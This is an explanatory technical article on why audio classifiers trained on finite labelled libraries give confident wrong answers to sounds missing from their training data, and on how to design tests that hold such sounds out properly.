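# Why sound classifiers fail on sounds missing from their training data, and how to test and reduce the failure

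## How sound classifiers work and the ways a sound can be new to them

A sound classifier is a program that names the sounds in a recording, such as a dog, a siren or rain. Engineers use classifiers to monitor city noise, track wildlife by its calls and pick out coughs in medical recordings. To build most classifiers, they gather a finite set of recordings, have people label each one, and adjust a neural network until its answers match the labels. These labelled recordings are a classifier's *sound library*. A classifier that can answer only with labels from a fixed list is a *closed-set classifier*.

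There are more kinds of sound than any such list includes. *Multi-Label Open-Set Audio Classification* (Sridhar and Cartwright, 2023) puts the number in everyday scenes at hundreds if not thousands, depending on how finely one divides them, and *Detect Any Sound* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives thousands. These are passing estimates, and nobody has counted. But the largest library in common use has only 527 labels, so a classifier in daily use will receive sounds that are not on its list.

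### From a recording to a list of scores

When a dog barks, a microphone measures the air pressure many thousands of times a second, and the resulting list of numbers is the *waveform*. *FSD50K* (Fonseca, Favory and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical set of steps for processing the waveform, starting with 22,050 numbers for each second of sound. Individually, these numbers are of little use, because shifting the bark by a thousandth of a second changes nearly all of them even though the sound is the same.

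The program first converts the waveform into a *spectrogram*, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. It cuts the one-second recording into overlapping 30-millisecond slices, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each slice in 96 bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which roughly matches how people hear pitch, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The program then takes the logarithm of each energy so that loud parts do not obscure quiet ones. The result is a grid of 101 by 96 numbers representing the bark.

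The next part of the network, the *encoder*, turns that grid into a much shorter list of numbers called the *embedding*. In the network that did best in the tests by Fonseca and colleagues, the encoder is a stack of convolutional layers. Small filters, three cells by three, slide across the grid, and each produces a large number wherever the grid matches its pattern. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so the patterns grow from edges and stripes into larger shapes. The network then condenses the result to 256 numbers, which can be thought of as a point in a space of 256 dimensions. Training moves these points until recordings with different labels are easy to separate. Embeddings vary in length. OpenL3, the encoder that Sridhar and Cartwright used, produces 6,144 numbers, while Google distributes its sound library as 128 numbers for each second of audio.

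For each label, the final layer, called the output layer, multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results to give one raw score. Fonseca and colleagues used 200 labels, so their program produces 200 scores. For a longer clip, it scores overlapping one-second pieces and averages the scores. YAMNet, a ready-made classifier in the catalogue of the machine-learning software library TensorFlow, also returns one score per label. One version takes in 15,600 waveform values, just under a second of sound, and returns 521 scores, none of which is for "something else".

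### Softmax and sigmoid outputs

The network's raw scores can be any number, positive or negative. It usually uses one of two rules to turn them into something like probabilities.

*Softmax* converts the raw scores z₁ to zₙ into scores that add up to one. The score of label k is exp(zₖ) divided by the sum exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ), so one label's score can rise only if others fall. This suits recordings that contain exactly one sound from the list. The *sigmoid* computes each label's score from its own raw score alone, as 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ)). Several labels can then score high together, as they should when a dog barks over a running engine, and all of them can score low.

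To see how much the choice matters, suppose a classifier has three labels and gives recording B a raw score exactly four points lower than recording A's on each.

| Label | A: raw | A: softmax | A: sigmoid | B: raw | B: softmax | B: sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | −2 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Meow | 0 | 0.11 | 0.50 | −4 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Door knock | −1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | −5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

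Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so it gives "bark" 84% for both recordings, even though recording B matched nothing well. The sigmoid scores reflect that poor match, and with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would return no label for B. This helps only if the network produces low raw scores for sounds outside its library, and neither formula ensures this. An empty answer is also ambiguous, since silence would produce it too.

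### What the libraries contain and what they leave out

Research on everyday sounds repeatedly uses three libraries. The largest, AudioSet, consists of excerpts from YouTube videos. Google released it in 2017 and gives its current size in *A large-scale dataset of manually annotated audio events*. Fonseca and colleagues built the second library, FSD50K. Piczak's *ESC-50* describes the third, which is the smallest and easiest to use. Both smaller libraries draw on Freesound, a website where people share recordings.

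| Library | Clips | Clip length | Total length | Labels | Labels on each clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | 2,084,320 | 10 s | about 5,800 hours | 527 | one or more |
| FSD50K | 51,197 | 0.3–30 s | 108 hours | 200 | one or more |
| ESC-50 | 2,000 | 5 s | 2.8 hours | 50 | exactly one |

ESC-50 is therefore a natural fit for softmax, and the other two for sigmoids.

The number of clips per label in AudioSet varies widely. In Google's own table of labels, "Music" and "Speech" each have about a million clips, while "Bark" has 2,632 and "Toothbrush" has 127, of which 60 belong to the test set. The accuracy of the labels also varies. Google's quality estimate is 100% for "Bark" and 30% for "Yip". AudioSet therefore may not have enough good examples of a sound even if the sound is on its label list.

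The list itself is the product of many small decisions. Gemmeke, Ellis and colleagues explain in *Audio Set* that they searched web text for phrases of the form "sounds, such as X and Y", which gave them over 3,000 candidate terms. They arranged the terms by hand, starting with the most promising, and stopped when the rest looked obscure or ill-defined. They merged categories that an ordinary listener could not reliably tell apart, which rules out most bird species, and folded very specific sounds into general ones, so that "walking on leaves" became "Walk, footsteps". This left 632 categories, 527 of which now have labelled clips. These were sensible choices for a general-purpose list, but they leave someone who needs to detect a particular bird species without a label for it.

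AudioSet lacks labels for some ordinary sounds, including washing machines, dishwashers, kettles, drones, staplers and mouse clicks. ESC-50 has about a thousandth as many clips but includes washing machines and mouse clicks, though it lacks speech, music, doorbells and telephones. When a user raised the mismatch in 2021 on *audioset-users*, a public mailing list, Dan Ellis, one of AudioSet's creators, said he was somewhat surprised that a few ESC-50 classes had no obvious AudioSet counterpart. In an informal trial on samples from the internet, a classifier trained on AudioSet gave two of these sounds wrong but reasonable labels: it mostly labelled washing machines "Liquid", with some "Train", and labelled mouse clicks "Computer keyboard".

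FSD50K has a different kind of gap. Fonseca and colleagues wanted at least 100 clips for each of their most specific labels, and merged most of the labels that fell short into broader ones. For example, they merged blenders, toothbrushes and the chopping of food into "Domestic sounds, home sounds". Their annotators discarded clips that contained only sounds outside the vocabulary. If a clip also contained a listed sound, they kept it and left the other sound unlabelled. A library's recordings can therefore include a kind of sound that its labels omit. Such a sound is still an *unseen class*, the usual term for a kind of sound with no labelled example in training.

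### Four ways for a sound to be new

Someone might train a dog-bark detector on recordings of barks, cats, doorbells, speech and vacuum cleaners, then install it in a block of flats.

One night a fox calls in the courtyard. The library has no fox calls, so the sound belongs to an unseen class. The owner may be satisfied if the detector reports that the sound is none of the listed ones. Or the owner may want "fox" as a new answer, in which case somebody has to give the detector examples or a description.

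Next, an old dog with a hoarse, wheezing bark moves in. No dog in the library sounds like it, but the right answer is still "bark", because the new sound is an unusual member of a known class. Some classes are far more varied than others, and Fonseca and colleagues suspect that this variety is one reason their networks did badly on labels such as "Boat, Water vehicle" and "Tap".

Whether a sound is an unseen class or an unusual example of a known one can depend more on the label list than on the sound. AudioSet has separate labels for a dog's bark, yip, howl, growl and whimper. FSD50K keeps "Bark" but merges "Yip" into "Dog", and ESC-50 has a single class for all dog sounds. If the training recordings contain no yips, a puppy's yip is an unseen class under AudioSet's labels but an unusual example of a dog sound under FSD50K's and ESC-50's.

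A third case is an ordinary dog barking in a tiled stairwell, recorded by a cheap microphone behind a closed door. The bark is familiar, but the recording conditions are new. Sound libraries can differ in recording conditions even when they use the same labels. Freesound users often own good equipment and set out to record a particular sound, whereas the sound on a YouTube video may be an afterthought. Fonseca and colleagues estimated how far the sound stands above the background noise, and got a median of 25 decibels for FSD50K, which is drawn from Freesound, and 10 for AudioSet, which is drawn from YouTube. Their measure was designed for speech, so the figures are rough, but a gap that large suggests that a detector trained on the cleaner library will face worse recordings in use. They left open how much its accuracy would suffer.

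Finally, the dog barks while someone is vacuuming. The library has many recordings of barks and of vacuum cleaners, but none of the two together. Both labels are correct, but the encoder receives one spectrogram in which the sounds overlap. No library can include every such mixture. Sridhar and Cartwright built artificial soundscapes with one to four overlapping sounds, and one of their models treated each combination in the training data as a separate label. The training data had about 8,000 combinations, while 54 labels, roughly the number they used, allow more than 340,000 combinations of up to four. They expected this model to do poorly on combinations it had not been trained on, perhaps flagging them as unknown, but their test recordings contained no new combinations, so this remains untested.

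Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for any difference between the recordings a classifier was trained on and those it receives in use. The term covers all four cases, so on its own it gives little information about what went wrong.

A detector that handles one of these cases may not handle another, and their requirements partly conflict. The detector must ignore large differences in sound to recognize the hoarse dog and the bark in the stairwell, but telling the fox from the dogs may require it to respond to smaller differences. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar would catch the fox but also reject the bark in the stairwell.

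Careful studies therefore report separate results. Cai and colleagues built a detector that looks for whatever sound the user specifies, in words or with an example recording, and scored it on both the label and the timing of each sound. It scored 50.9 in the closed-set test and 33.9 on classes left out of its labelled training data. It scored 42.2 on DESED, a separate collection of household sounds that they had not used to train it, and beat a standard network trained on DESED. The three tests use different sets of labels and slightly different scoring, so the gaps do not show how much harder one task is than another, but nobody could have predicted the score on the left-out classes from the closed-set score.

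### Pretraining, and what "absent from training" means

Most current classifiers go through at least two rounds of training. In the first, called *pretraining*, engineers train an encoder on a very large collection, often AudioSet. They then attach a new output layer and train again on a smaller library for the task. In this second round, they may keep the encoder *frozen*, leaving its weights unchanged and training only the layers on top, or they may adjust the encoder too, which is called *fine-tuning*.

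Pretraining can raise scores substantially. In Piczak's list of published results on ESC-50, an early convolutional network trained only on ESC-50 scores 64.5%, while several networks pretrained on larger collections score between 95% and 98%. Part of that gap comes from better network designs, but the list also includes a fairer comparison, in which versions of a network called SoundNet were tested with and without pretraining. The eight-layer version scored 51.1% when trained only on ESC-50 and 74.2% when first trained on unlabelled videos. The five-layer version improved only from 65.0% to 66.1%. Pretraining helped the eight-layer version more because that network was too large to train well on ESC-50's 2,000 clips alone.

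When a classifier is trained in two rounds, a sound can be absent from one and present in the other. Take an encoder pretrained on AudioSet and fine-tuned on ESC-50. AudioSet has no label for washing machines, but ESC-50 has a whole class of them. The opposite case, a sound present in pretraining but absent from fine-tuning, is more common in research and easier to overlook. To test whether a classifier can detect unknown sounds, Sridhar and Cartwright withheld about 35 of their 89 classes from its training. But their frozen encoder had been pretrained on the environmental part of AudioSet, and the withheld classes came from FSD50K, which shares all but five of its 200 labels with AudioSet. The encoder had therefore very probably been trained on many of the kinds of sound that were withheld from the layers above it. The test fairly represents how people build such systems today, but it is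 weaker evidence about sounds absent from every stage of training, such as those of a machine invented next year.

Text can also give a network information about a class. In reviewing earlier work, Cai and colleagues distinguish "zero-shot" learning, with no exposure to the new classes in training, from "open-vocabulary" learning, which may use captions. Their own detector uses captions through CLAP, a network pretrained on pairs of recordings and texts, yet they also call its result on DESED "zero-shot", so the term alone does not establish what a network was trained on. A network trained on a recording whose caption mentions a fox has had an example of a fox, even though the caption is not a label in the usual sense.

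## Why training on a finite library leaves a network unprepared for new sounds

A closed-set classifier gives confident wrong answers to unseen classes partly because its output layer scores its known labels only relative to each other. The encoder may also have lost the details that distinguish the new sound, in which case a better output layer would not help.

### The output layer compares known labels with each other

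Suppose a softmax classifier has three labels, bark, siren and rain. Its input is the sound of a theremin, an electronic instrument with a wailing, gliding tone, and it produces raw scores of 4 for bark, 1 for siren and 0.5 for rain. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, and softmax divides each by their sum, so bark receives 93%. That percentage compares bark only with siren and rain, not with theremins or any other sound outside the list. Because the three percentages must add up to 100, the top label always receives at least a third of the total, whatever the sound.

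If the raw scores were doubled to 8, 2 and 1, bark would receive 99.7%. Training encourages such large scores because it usually minimizes a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the right label's share. For a real bark, the penalty is 0.077 with the first set of scores and 0.003 with the doubled set. Once the network ranks the labels correctly for its training recordings, it can therefore keep lowering the penalty by widening the gaps between scores, and the same weights may widen the gaps for the theremin too.

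Adding the same amount to every score leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty does not train the network to use the overall level of the scores to indicate how well a recording matches anything in the library. *Deep Transfer Learning for Multiple Class Novelty Detection* (2019) makes a similar criticism. In its example, an image classifier trained on calculators but not playing cards responded to both with similar filters and a similar pattern of final scores.

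*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also gives a mathematical explanation for high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every raw score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the top two scores almost always grows in proportion to the distance, and as it grows, softmax gives the top class a probability closer and closer to 1.

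*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that real inputs cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, so confidence cannot rise without limit. A digital recording, for example, has a maximum level, and because the spectrogram holds logarithms, turning up the volume adds the same amount to every cell instead of multiplying each cell's value. The theorem shows that distance alone does not lower a network's confidence, but this doesn't mean that a theremin, whose spectrogram has ordinary values, will get a high score.

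Experiments on audio suggest that classifiers give many unknown sounds confidence scores as high as those they give known sounds. In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Bukhsh and Saeed (2022) trained a network from scratch on six human vocal sounds, including coughs and sneezes. It labelled 90.75% of its test clips correctly. They then tested it on seven other collections, mostly of speech, using a threshold on the top softmax score that 95% of the known clips passed. On average, 64% of the clips from the other collections also passed. For ESC-50 the figure was 58%, although the coughing and sneezing classes it shares with the training data make up only 4% of its clips.

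A second network design, trained on the same vocal sounds, let through 36% on average, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the network. The problem can persist even when accuracy on known classes is high. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish seven of the 15 machines in a collection. It was 97.6% accurate, yet 36% of the clips from the other eight machines passed the same kind of threshold. These pass rates do not measure confidence itself, because a classifier that is often unsure about known clips needs a low threshold, which unknown clips can pass without scoring very high.

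A low top score does not show that a sound is unknown either. If a dog barks while a siren passes, softmax may give each label a score of about half, even though the library contains both sounds. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many detection methods confuse uncertainty about which known label applies with uncertainty about whether any of them does. They tested this with ImageNet, a large library of labelled pictures. Networks were much less certain about pictures to which several known labels applied than about other known pictures. Scores based on this uncertainty separated the multi-label pictures from pictures of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random known example as more familiar than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

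Sigmoids remove the forced choice, but they would turn the theremin's raw scores of 4, 1 and 0.5 into 98%, 73% and 62%, so a classifier with a threshold of 50% would report a dog, a siren and rain. A network trained with sigmoids would produce different raw scores, and they might all be low, but its training does little to ensure this. It learns each label from examples of "yes" and "no", and the "no" examples for bark are the library's other recordings, here sirens and rain. These examples teach the network to give sirens and rain a low bark score, but its bark score for a theremin depends on how much the theremin resembles those sounds.

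The way people build libraries makes this worse. Every clip in AudioSet and FSD50K has at least one label, so a network trained on either gets no examples where the right answer is "none of these".

Adding an "other" label with its own training examples extends the finite library by a few more kinds of thing, but the network is still unprepared for the rest. Li and colleagues tried this with pictures, training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network recognised bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

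### Label training can discard what a new class needs

The output layer receives only the embedding, so if the encoder gives a theremin and a siren the same embedding, no output layer can separate them.

Training on labels teaches the encoder to keep information that separates the known classes, but does not specifically train it to keep anything else. A network can tell barks from rain by the sharp start of each bark, without representing pitch in much detail. It would then place a new class that differs from barks mainly in pitch close to the barks. The network may also rely on a *shortcut*, a cue that is not part of the sound itself, such as a background hum that happens to accompany one class in the library.

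Li and colleagues showed the effect on a small scale by training a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then testing it on pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats'. A detector that measured distance from the known classes had an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing.

The overlap also occurred in networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings of both known and unknown pictures, which gave it an unrealistic advantage because it had examples of the unknowns it was meant to detect. It still could not fully separate the two groups. Even with the largest encoder, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than five points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this remaining error irreducible, which is a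 little too strong, since their classifier could only draw a flat boundary through the embedding space and a more flexible one might do better.

Training on labels also tends to pull the embeddings of each class towards a single point, an effect called *neural collapse*. If the collapse were complete, a classifier for barks, sirens and rain would produce only three different embeddings. Every bark would have the same embedding, so nobody could later use the embeddings to tell puppies from adult dogs. Real networks collapse only partly, and more in some layers than in others.

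In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) used this variation to measure how collapse affects learning new classes. For each of several layers in a network trained on 100 classes of pictures, they trained a new classifier to recognise unseen classes from that layer's output. The new classifiers tended to do worse on more collapsed layers (correlation −0.60). But more collapsed layers tended to be better for detecting unknown pictures (correlation +0.77), presumably because tight clusters leave more empty space between them. A sound classifier's embedding may therefore be good for rejecting a fox call as unknown but poor for learning the label "fox".

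Averaging can lose information as well. Many encoders produce an embedding for each piece of the input, and a later step averages them. Hofmann and colleagues give an example with two pieces, each embedded as two numbers. In every known example, one piece lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In every unknown example, the pieces lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The pieces are easy to tell apart, but both averages are close to (0, 0). Their method gives some pieces more weight than others, and when it was used on the machine recordings, the share of unknown clips that passed fell from 36% to 22%. This suggests that the encoder held information about the unknown machines that the softmax score did not use. However, the two methods differ in more than averaging, so the result does not show how much of the improvement is due to the change in averaging.

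### Held-out sounds in the Doppelganger benchmark

The experiments on label training so far used images. The most direct evidence from sound comes from *Doppelganger* (Ash, 2026), a benchmark built mainly to test whether a network can match a synthetic sound effect to the real recording that a generator made it from. To test this on new kinds of sound, Ash compared several training methods and withheld some kinds of sound from each.

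The recordings came from FSD50K. Ash mapped the dataset's 200 labels onto 34 broader sound events, such as doors, rain, footsteps and glass, and selected 13,579 clips. Ash then kept only the clips whose event was among the five best matches found by CLAP, the network pretrained on pairs of recordings and texts. This left 10,420 clips. Ash used the generator Stable Audio Open to make a synthetic version of each one by altering the real recording.

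CLAP also served as the main encoder and stayed frozen. Ash trained a small network on top of it to turn CLAP's 512 numbers into 256. For each clip in a batch of 1,024, a softmax converted its similarities to the other clips into shares, and the penalty was low when the matching clips had large shares. In one version, Ash used class labels to match each clip with every other clip of the same event, real or synthetic. In another, each clip matched only its own twin.

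The test ranked 3,065 real clips by their similarity to a synthetic query clip. Ash scored the ranking by *mean average precision*, which measures how near the top the clips of the same event as the query come, where 1 is perfect. Ash also measured how often the exact source recording came first, which would happen by chance about 0.03% of the time. For the held-out test, Ash divided the events into five groups and trained five times, each time withholding one group and testing only on that group.

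| Training on top of the frozen encoder | Same event, events in training | Same event, held-out events | Exact source first, held-out events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.611 |
| Class labels | 0.558 | 0.169 | 0.269 |
| Clip-and-twin pairs | not reported | 0.262 | 0.800 |

Compared with using CLAP unchanged, training on class labels greatly improved the ranking for events in the training data but halved the score for events outside it. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels was almost as bad at finding the exact source, scoring 0.282, so the method of comparing clips did not cause the failure.

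Training on pairs raised exact matching on new events from 0.611 to 0.800, with an improvement in all five groups, but did not help the network group sounds of the same kind. This makes sense given what each kind of training rewards. To match a clip to its twin, the added layers must preserve what distinguishes one recording of a door from another and ignore whatever the generator changed, and both abilities are useful for other sounds. Class labels reward the layers for ignoring the differences between doors, and neither training task shows which differences matter for a held-out kind of sound.

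The skill that carried over was still narrow. When Ash tested the same layers on twins from a different generator, AudioLDM, exact matching rose only from 0.061 to 0.085. AudioLDM's twins were less faithful to their sources, which made the task harder for any method, but the layers had evidently also learned a good deal that was specific to one generator.

Ash repeated the exact-matching test with five other encoders, none of which had been used to filter the clips. With all six encoders, label training reduced exact matching on held-out events, to between 0.27 and 0.49, and pair training increased it, to between 0.73 and 0.99. The results for grouping by event varied somewhat more between encoders. Three encoders that had learned from audio without labels started with low scores, between 0.11 and 0.17, and the added layers raised these by only 0.01 to 0.05.

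The 34 events are broad, so Ash also ran the test with 65 narrower ones, such as doorbells and thunder. Label training reduced the score for held-out events from 0.406 to 0.273, a loss of about a third, compared with half for the broader events. The loss may be smaller because a longer list of labels forces the layers to keep more detail, but the two tests also used different selections of clips.

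As in Sridhar and Cartwright's test, "unseen" here means only that the added layers were not trained on the sounds. Ash did not control CLAP's earlier training, which very probably included most of these everyday sounds. The results therefore show that label training can spoil an ability the encoder already had. This matters to anyone who adapts a pretrained encoder to a short list of labels.

The scores also depend on distances in the embedding space. A held-out event's score would fall if the embedding lost the information about it, or if it kept the information in a form that distance no longer reflects. Training a new classifier on the held-out events, as Harun and colleagues did with pictures, would help separate the two explanations. Every query was also synthetic, so the scores reflect both recognition of the event and robustness to the generator's changes.

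### Does the network notice novelty or miss the familiar?

Even a network with these faults often gives unknown inputs somewhat lower scores than known ones, which is why a threshold can work at all. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that the scores fall mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network has detected anything new.

In this account, each number in the embedding measures how strongly a learned pattern is present. The raw score for bark is a weighted sum of these numbers, with positive weights on the patterns that barks usually contain. A theremin activates few of those patterns, so its bark score is low. If it also lacks the patterns of sirens and rain, all three scores are low. A low highest score can therefore indicate an unfamiliar sound, without any part of the network having to respond specifically to theremins.

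Dietterich and Guyer tested the idea on images. In one network trained on six classes, pictures of known objects strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with six for pictures of new objects. They then trained a network on eight kinds of object and blurred the object in each picture but not the background, so any feature that changed had to be responding to the object. They divided these features into four types, according to whether blurring raised or lowered the feature and whether the feature raised or lowered the score.

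The picture of a new object that was least familiar to the network had a top raw score well below the usual level for known objects. Features that normally respond to a known object and raise its score accounted for 6.2 points of the drop. Features that normally stay inactive when the object is present accounted for 1.1 points, and the other two types together accounted for less than 0.2. That picture was an extreme case, but across all 857 pictures of new objects, the first type of feature accounted for nearly all the variation in how unfamiliar the pictures were to the network.

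They also derived three predictions:

- **The highest raw score should detect new classes better than a distance that takes in all features**, because it considers only the features relevant to each class. With six known and four new classes, its AUROC was 0.883, against 0.597 for a standard distance measure.
- **Hiding a known object should make it seem new.** Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
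- **Training on additional classes should help**, because it gives the network more features. With ten known classes and ten new ones, adding 80 further classes to the training raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

All three predictions held, although the third would also follow from any theory in which richer training produces a richer embedding.

The evidence from sound is mixed. Bukhsh and Saeed scaled every embedding to length one, which removes information about how strongly the features respond overall. They then measured the distance from each test clip to its nearest neighbours among the training clips. For the network trained on vocal sounds, this method gave an average AUROC of 0.924, against 0.849 for the top softmax score. This suggests that a weak overall response is not the only sign of an unknown sound.

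This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis but does not refute it. When only some familiar features are missing, the proportions between the numbers change, and scaling does not remove that change. Bukhsh and Saeed also did not test the highest raw score, the measure that Dietterich and Guyer favour. Their unknown clips came from other collections, with different recording conditions, whereas most of Dietterich and Guyer's tests drew known and new classes from the same collection. Distance may do well partly because it detects the difference between collections. A closer equivalent of the blurring experiment would mask the bark in a recording, leave the background alone, and check which features change.

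If the hypothesis holds for sound, overlapping sounds are a serious problem. Dietterich and Guyer expect their detector to fail when a picture contains both a familiar and a new object, because the familiar one activates all the usual features and keeps the score high. They suggest locating each object in the picture and scoring it separately, but overlapping sounds share the same cells of the spectrogram, so a theremin playing while a dog barks is harder to isolate. Conversely, a vacuum cleaner that drowns out much of a bark could make a familiar dog seem new. New sounds that closely resemble known ones are also hard to detect, a problem *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

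The third prediction matters for extending a library. Adding classes helped, but adding examples of the same classes may not. Li and colleagues trained an output layer that also estimates the uncertainty in its own weights, using pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added more of these pictures, the estimated uncertainty fell and the layer got worse at detecting pictures of anything else. A thousand more barks would probably help with the theremin less than a few recordings each of a violin, a kettle and a squeaking hinge.

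### What the theory of learning guarantees

Standard learning theory promises that a classifier's error in use will be close to its error in training, given enough examples, but it assumes that both sets of recordings come from the same source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what remains of that promise when the sources differ. Their theorem concerns classifiers with two possible answers, such as "bark" and "not bark". Leaving out a term for the limited number of recordings, it states:

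error in use ≤ error on the training source + ½*d* + λ

The quantity *d* measures how much the two sources differ in ways this family of classifiers can distinguish. The value of ½*d* is the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often a pair disagrees on one source and how often it disagrees on the other. Measuring it requires recordings from both sources but no labels. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on both sources that any single classifier in the family achieves. Measuring λ would require labels for the recordings met in use, and the engineer usually doesn't have those labels.

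The proof compares the trained classifier with that best one. In use, the trained classifier's error is at most the best one's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most ½*d* higher in use than on the training source. On the training source, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

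Suppose a bark detector has an error of 5% on the training source, ½*d* is 10% and λ is 4%. Without the omitted term, its error in use is at most their sum, 19%. But that term can be much larger than the other three. For a simple linear classifier on CLAP's 512 numbers, with 10,000 unlabelled clips from each source and 95% confidence, it is about 400%, which makes the limit uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what a low error depends on than for calculating an error rate.

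An unseen class makes one of the terms, λ, large. The theorem is stated for two labels, but the same steps work for more. Suppose 30% of the recordings in use are of theremins and the classifier's only labels are bark, siren and rain. Every classifier with these three labels, including the best one, mislabels every theremin, so λ is at least 30%. Ben-David and colleagues say that when λ is large, we can't expect to learn a good classifier from the training source alone, and *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) likewise concludes that the guarantee disappears.

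For a detector that outputs only "bark" or "not bark", λ may be close to zero, because "not bark" is the right output for a theremin. But if the family of classifiers is flexible enough, it contains two that agree on every recording in the library and disagree on every theremin, which makes ½*d* at least 30%. One of the two is right about theremins and the other is wrong, and no recording in the library would show which one the engineer has trained.

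## Building a test whose sounds are truly absent from training

Testing a classifier on theremins shows how it handles a new sound only if no theremin recordings were used in training. This is hard to ensure because datasets share recordings. A single Freesound clip can end up in ESC-50, a pretraining collection and a competition's test set. A careful tester decides what kind of novelty to test, holds out whole classes, keeps related recordings in the same split, checks what the encoder was pretrained on, and reports results for the held-out classes separately. Skipping a step usually makes the classifier look better than it is.

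### Decide what should be new

For the bark detector, a tester could exclude one dog, every stairwell recording, or every fox from the training data. A tester who hasn't chosen between these tests may use an accurate score to support the wrong claim.

For example, *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) presents underwater recordings of 4,218 vessels, split so that no vessel appears in both training and test, although classes such as tug and tanker do. The test therefore measures how well a network recognises a new tug as a tug, but not how it handles a type of vessel that has no label.

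The choice also determines what counts as a right answer. A closed-set classifier cannot output the label of a held-out class, so it would score zero on exact labels however good its encoder was. The tester needs a task that allows a right answer, such as reporting the sound as unknown, learning its label from a few examples or a description, or assigning it to a broader category. DCASE's *Heterogeneous Audio Classification*, a task in a yearly research challenge, penalises an answer more heavily if it gets the broad category wrong as well as the specific one. Under such a rule, mistaking a kora, a West African string instrument, for a guitar would lower the score less than mistaking it for a siren.

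### Hold out whole classes

The next step is to remove every recording of the chosen classes from the training data. A random split of the clips does not do this, because it leaves all but the rarest classes in both the training and test sets. Removing the clips labelled "fox" may not be enough either, because a farmyard recording labelled "chicken" may also contain a fox.

The tester also needs a second group of held-out classes for design choices, such as where to set a threshold. Otherwise the engineer will fit those choices to the test classes, and the score will be too high even though the network never trained on those classes.

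### The Making Sense of Sounds challenge

One early competition aimed to test generalisation to new sounds but split its clips at random. In *Generalisation in Environmental Sound Classification*, Kroos, Bones and colleagues (2019) wanted machines to recognise a dulcimer or a kora as a musical instrument without having heard one before, as people can. They took sounds matching the 60 most popular search terms on Freesound and had 101 people sort and label them. A cluster analysis of the labels produced five broad categories: nature, music, human, effects and urban.

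The organisers then collected 2,000 five-second clips, 400 per category, and set aside 500 for the test. Their baseline, a convolutional network trained only on the other 1,500, was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It scored 95% on music, 88% on effects, 81% on human sounds and 70% on both nature and urban sounds. The two best entries reached 93%.

These scores would be impressive if the test had consisted of new kinds of sound, but probably very little of it did. On the competition's web page, CVSSP's *Making Sense of Sounds Data Challenge*, the organisers say only that a sound type might be missing from one of the two sets. Neither they nor Kroos and colleagues say how many test types were missing from training. Anyone could count them using the public data record, *Making Sense Of Sounds Data for the machine learning challenge 2018* (2018), which includes the sound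 type of every file.

If the organisers assigned clips without regard to type, a type with one clip had a 25% chance of appearing only in the test set, a type with two had about a 6% chance, and a type with five had less than a 0.1% chance. According to CVSSP, most types had several clips. Even if 100 of the 2,000 clips were the only ones of their type, about 25 would land in the test set and make up 5% of it. The baseline could have got all of those wrong and still scored 80.8%, so its score mainly reflects its performance on new recordings of familiar types.

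Even a sound type missing from the training set may not have been new to some entries. The rules allowed outside recordings and pretrained networks, and five of the 11 teams reused networks trained on other data. The test clips came from public sources, including Freesound and ESC-50, so that other data may have included some of them.

Each category contains very different sounds, yet the baseline could tell the categories apart. Kroos and colleagues consider two explanations. One is an accidental bias in the recordings. For example, if all the music came from better microphones in quieter rooms, the network could identify music by its recording quality. They call this very unlikely because many different people made the recordings in varied circumstances. They find it more plausible that the sounds within each category share some acoustic characteristics.

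They dismiss bias too quickly, at least for music. One of their three sources was the Cambridge-MT Multitrack Download Library, a music collection that presumably supplied few clips to the other categories. The network may have recognised some of the music by its source, and music was its best category. This objection is weaker for effects, where the baseline also did well.

A third explanation requires neither bias nor shared acoustics. If most sound types appear in training, the network could learn separately that guitars are music and that pianos are music, without finding anything that all music has in common. Kroos and colleagues suggest that competitors could do a version of this by identifying the sound type first and then looking up its category. Holding whole sound types out of training would test this explanation. If the network still classified an unfamiliar instrument as music,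 and the clip came from a source that also supplied other categories, shared acoustics would become the best explanation.

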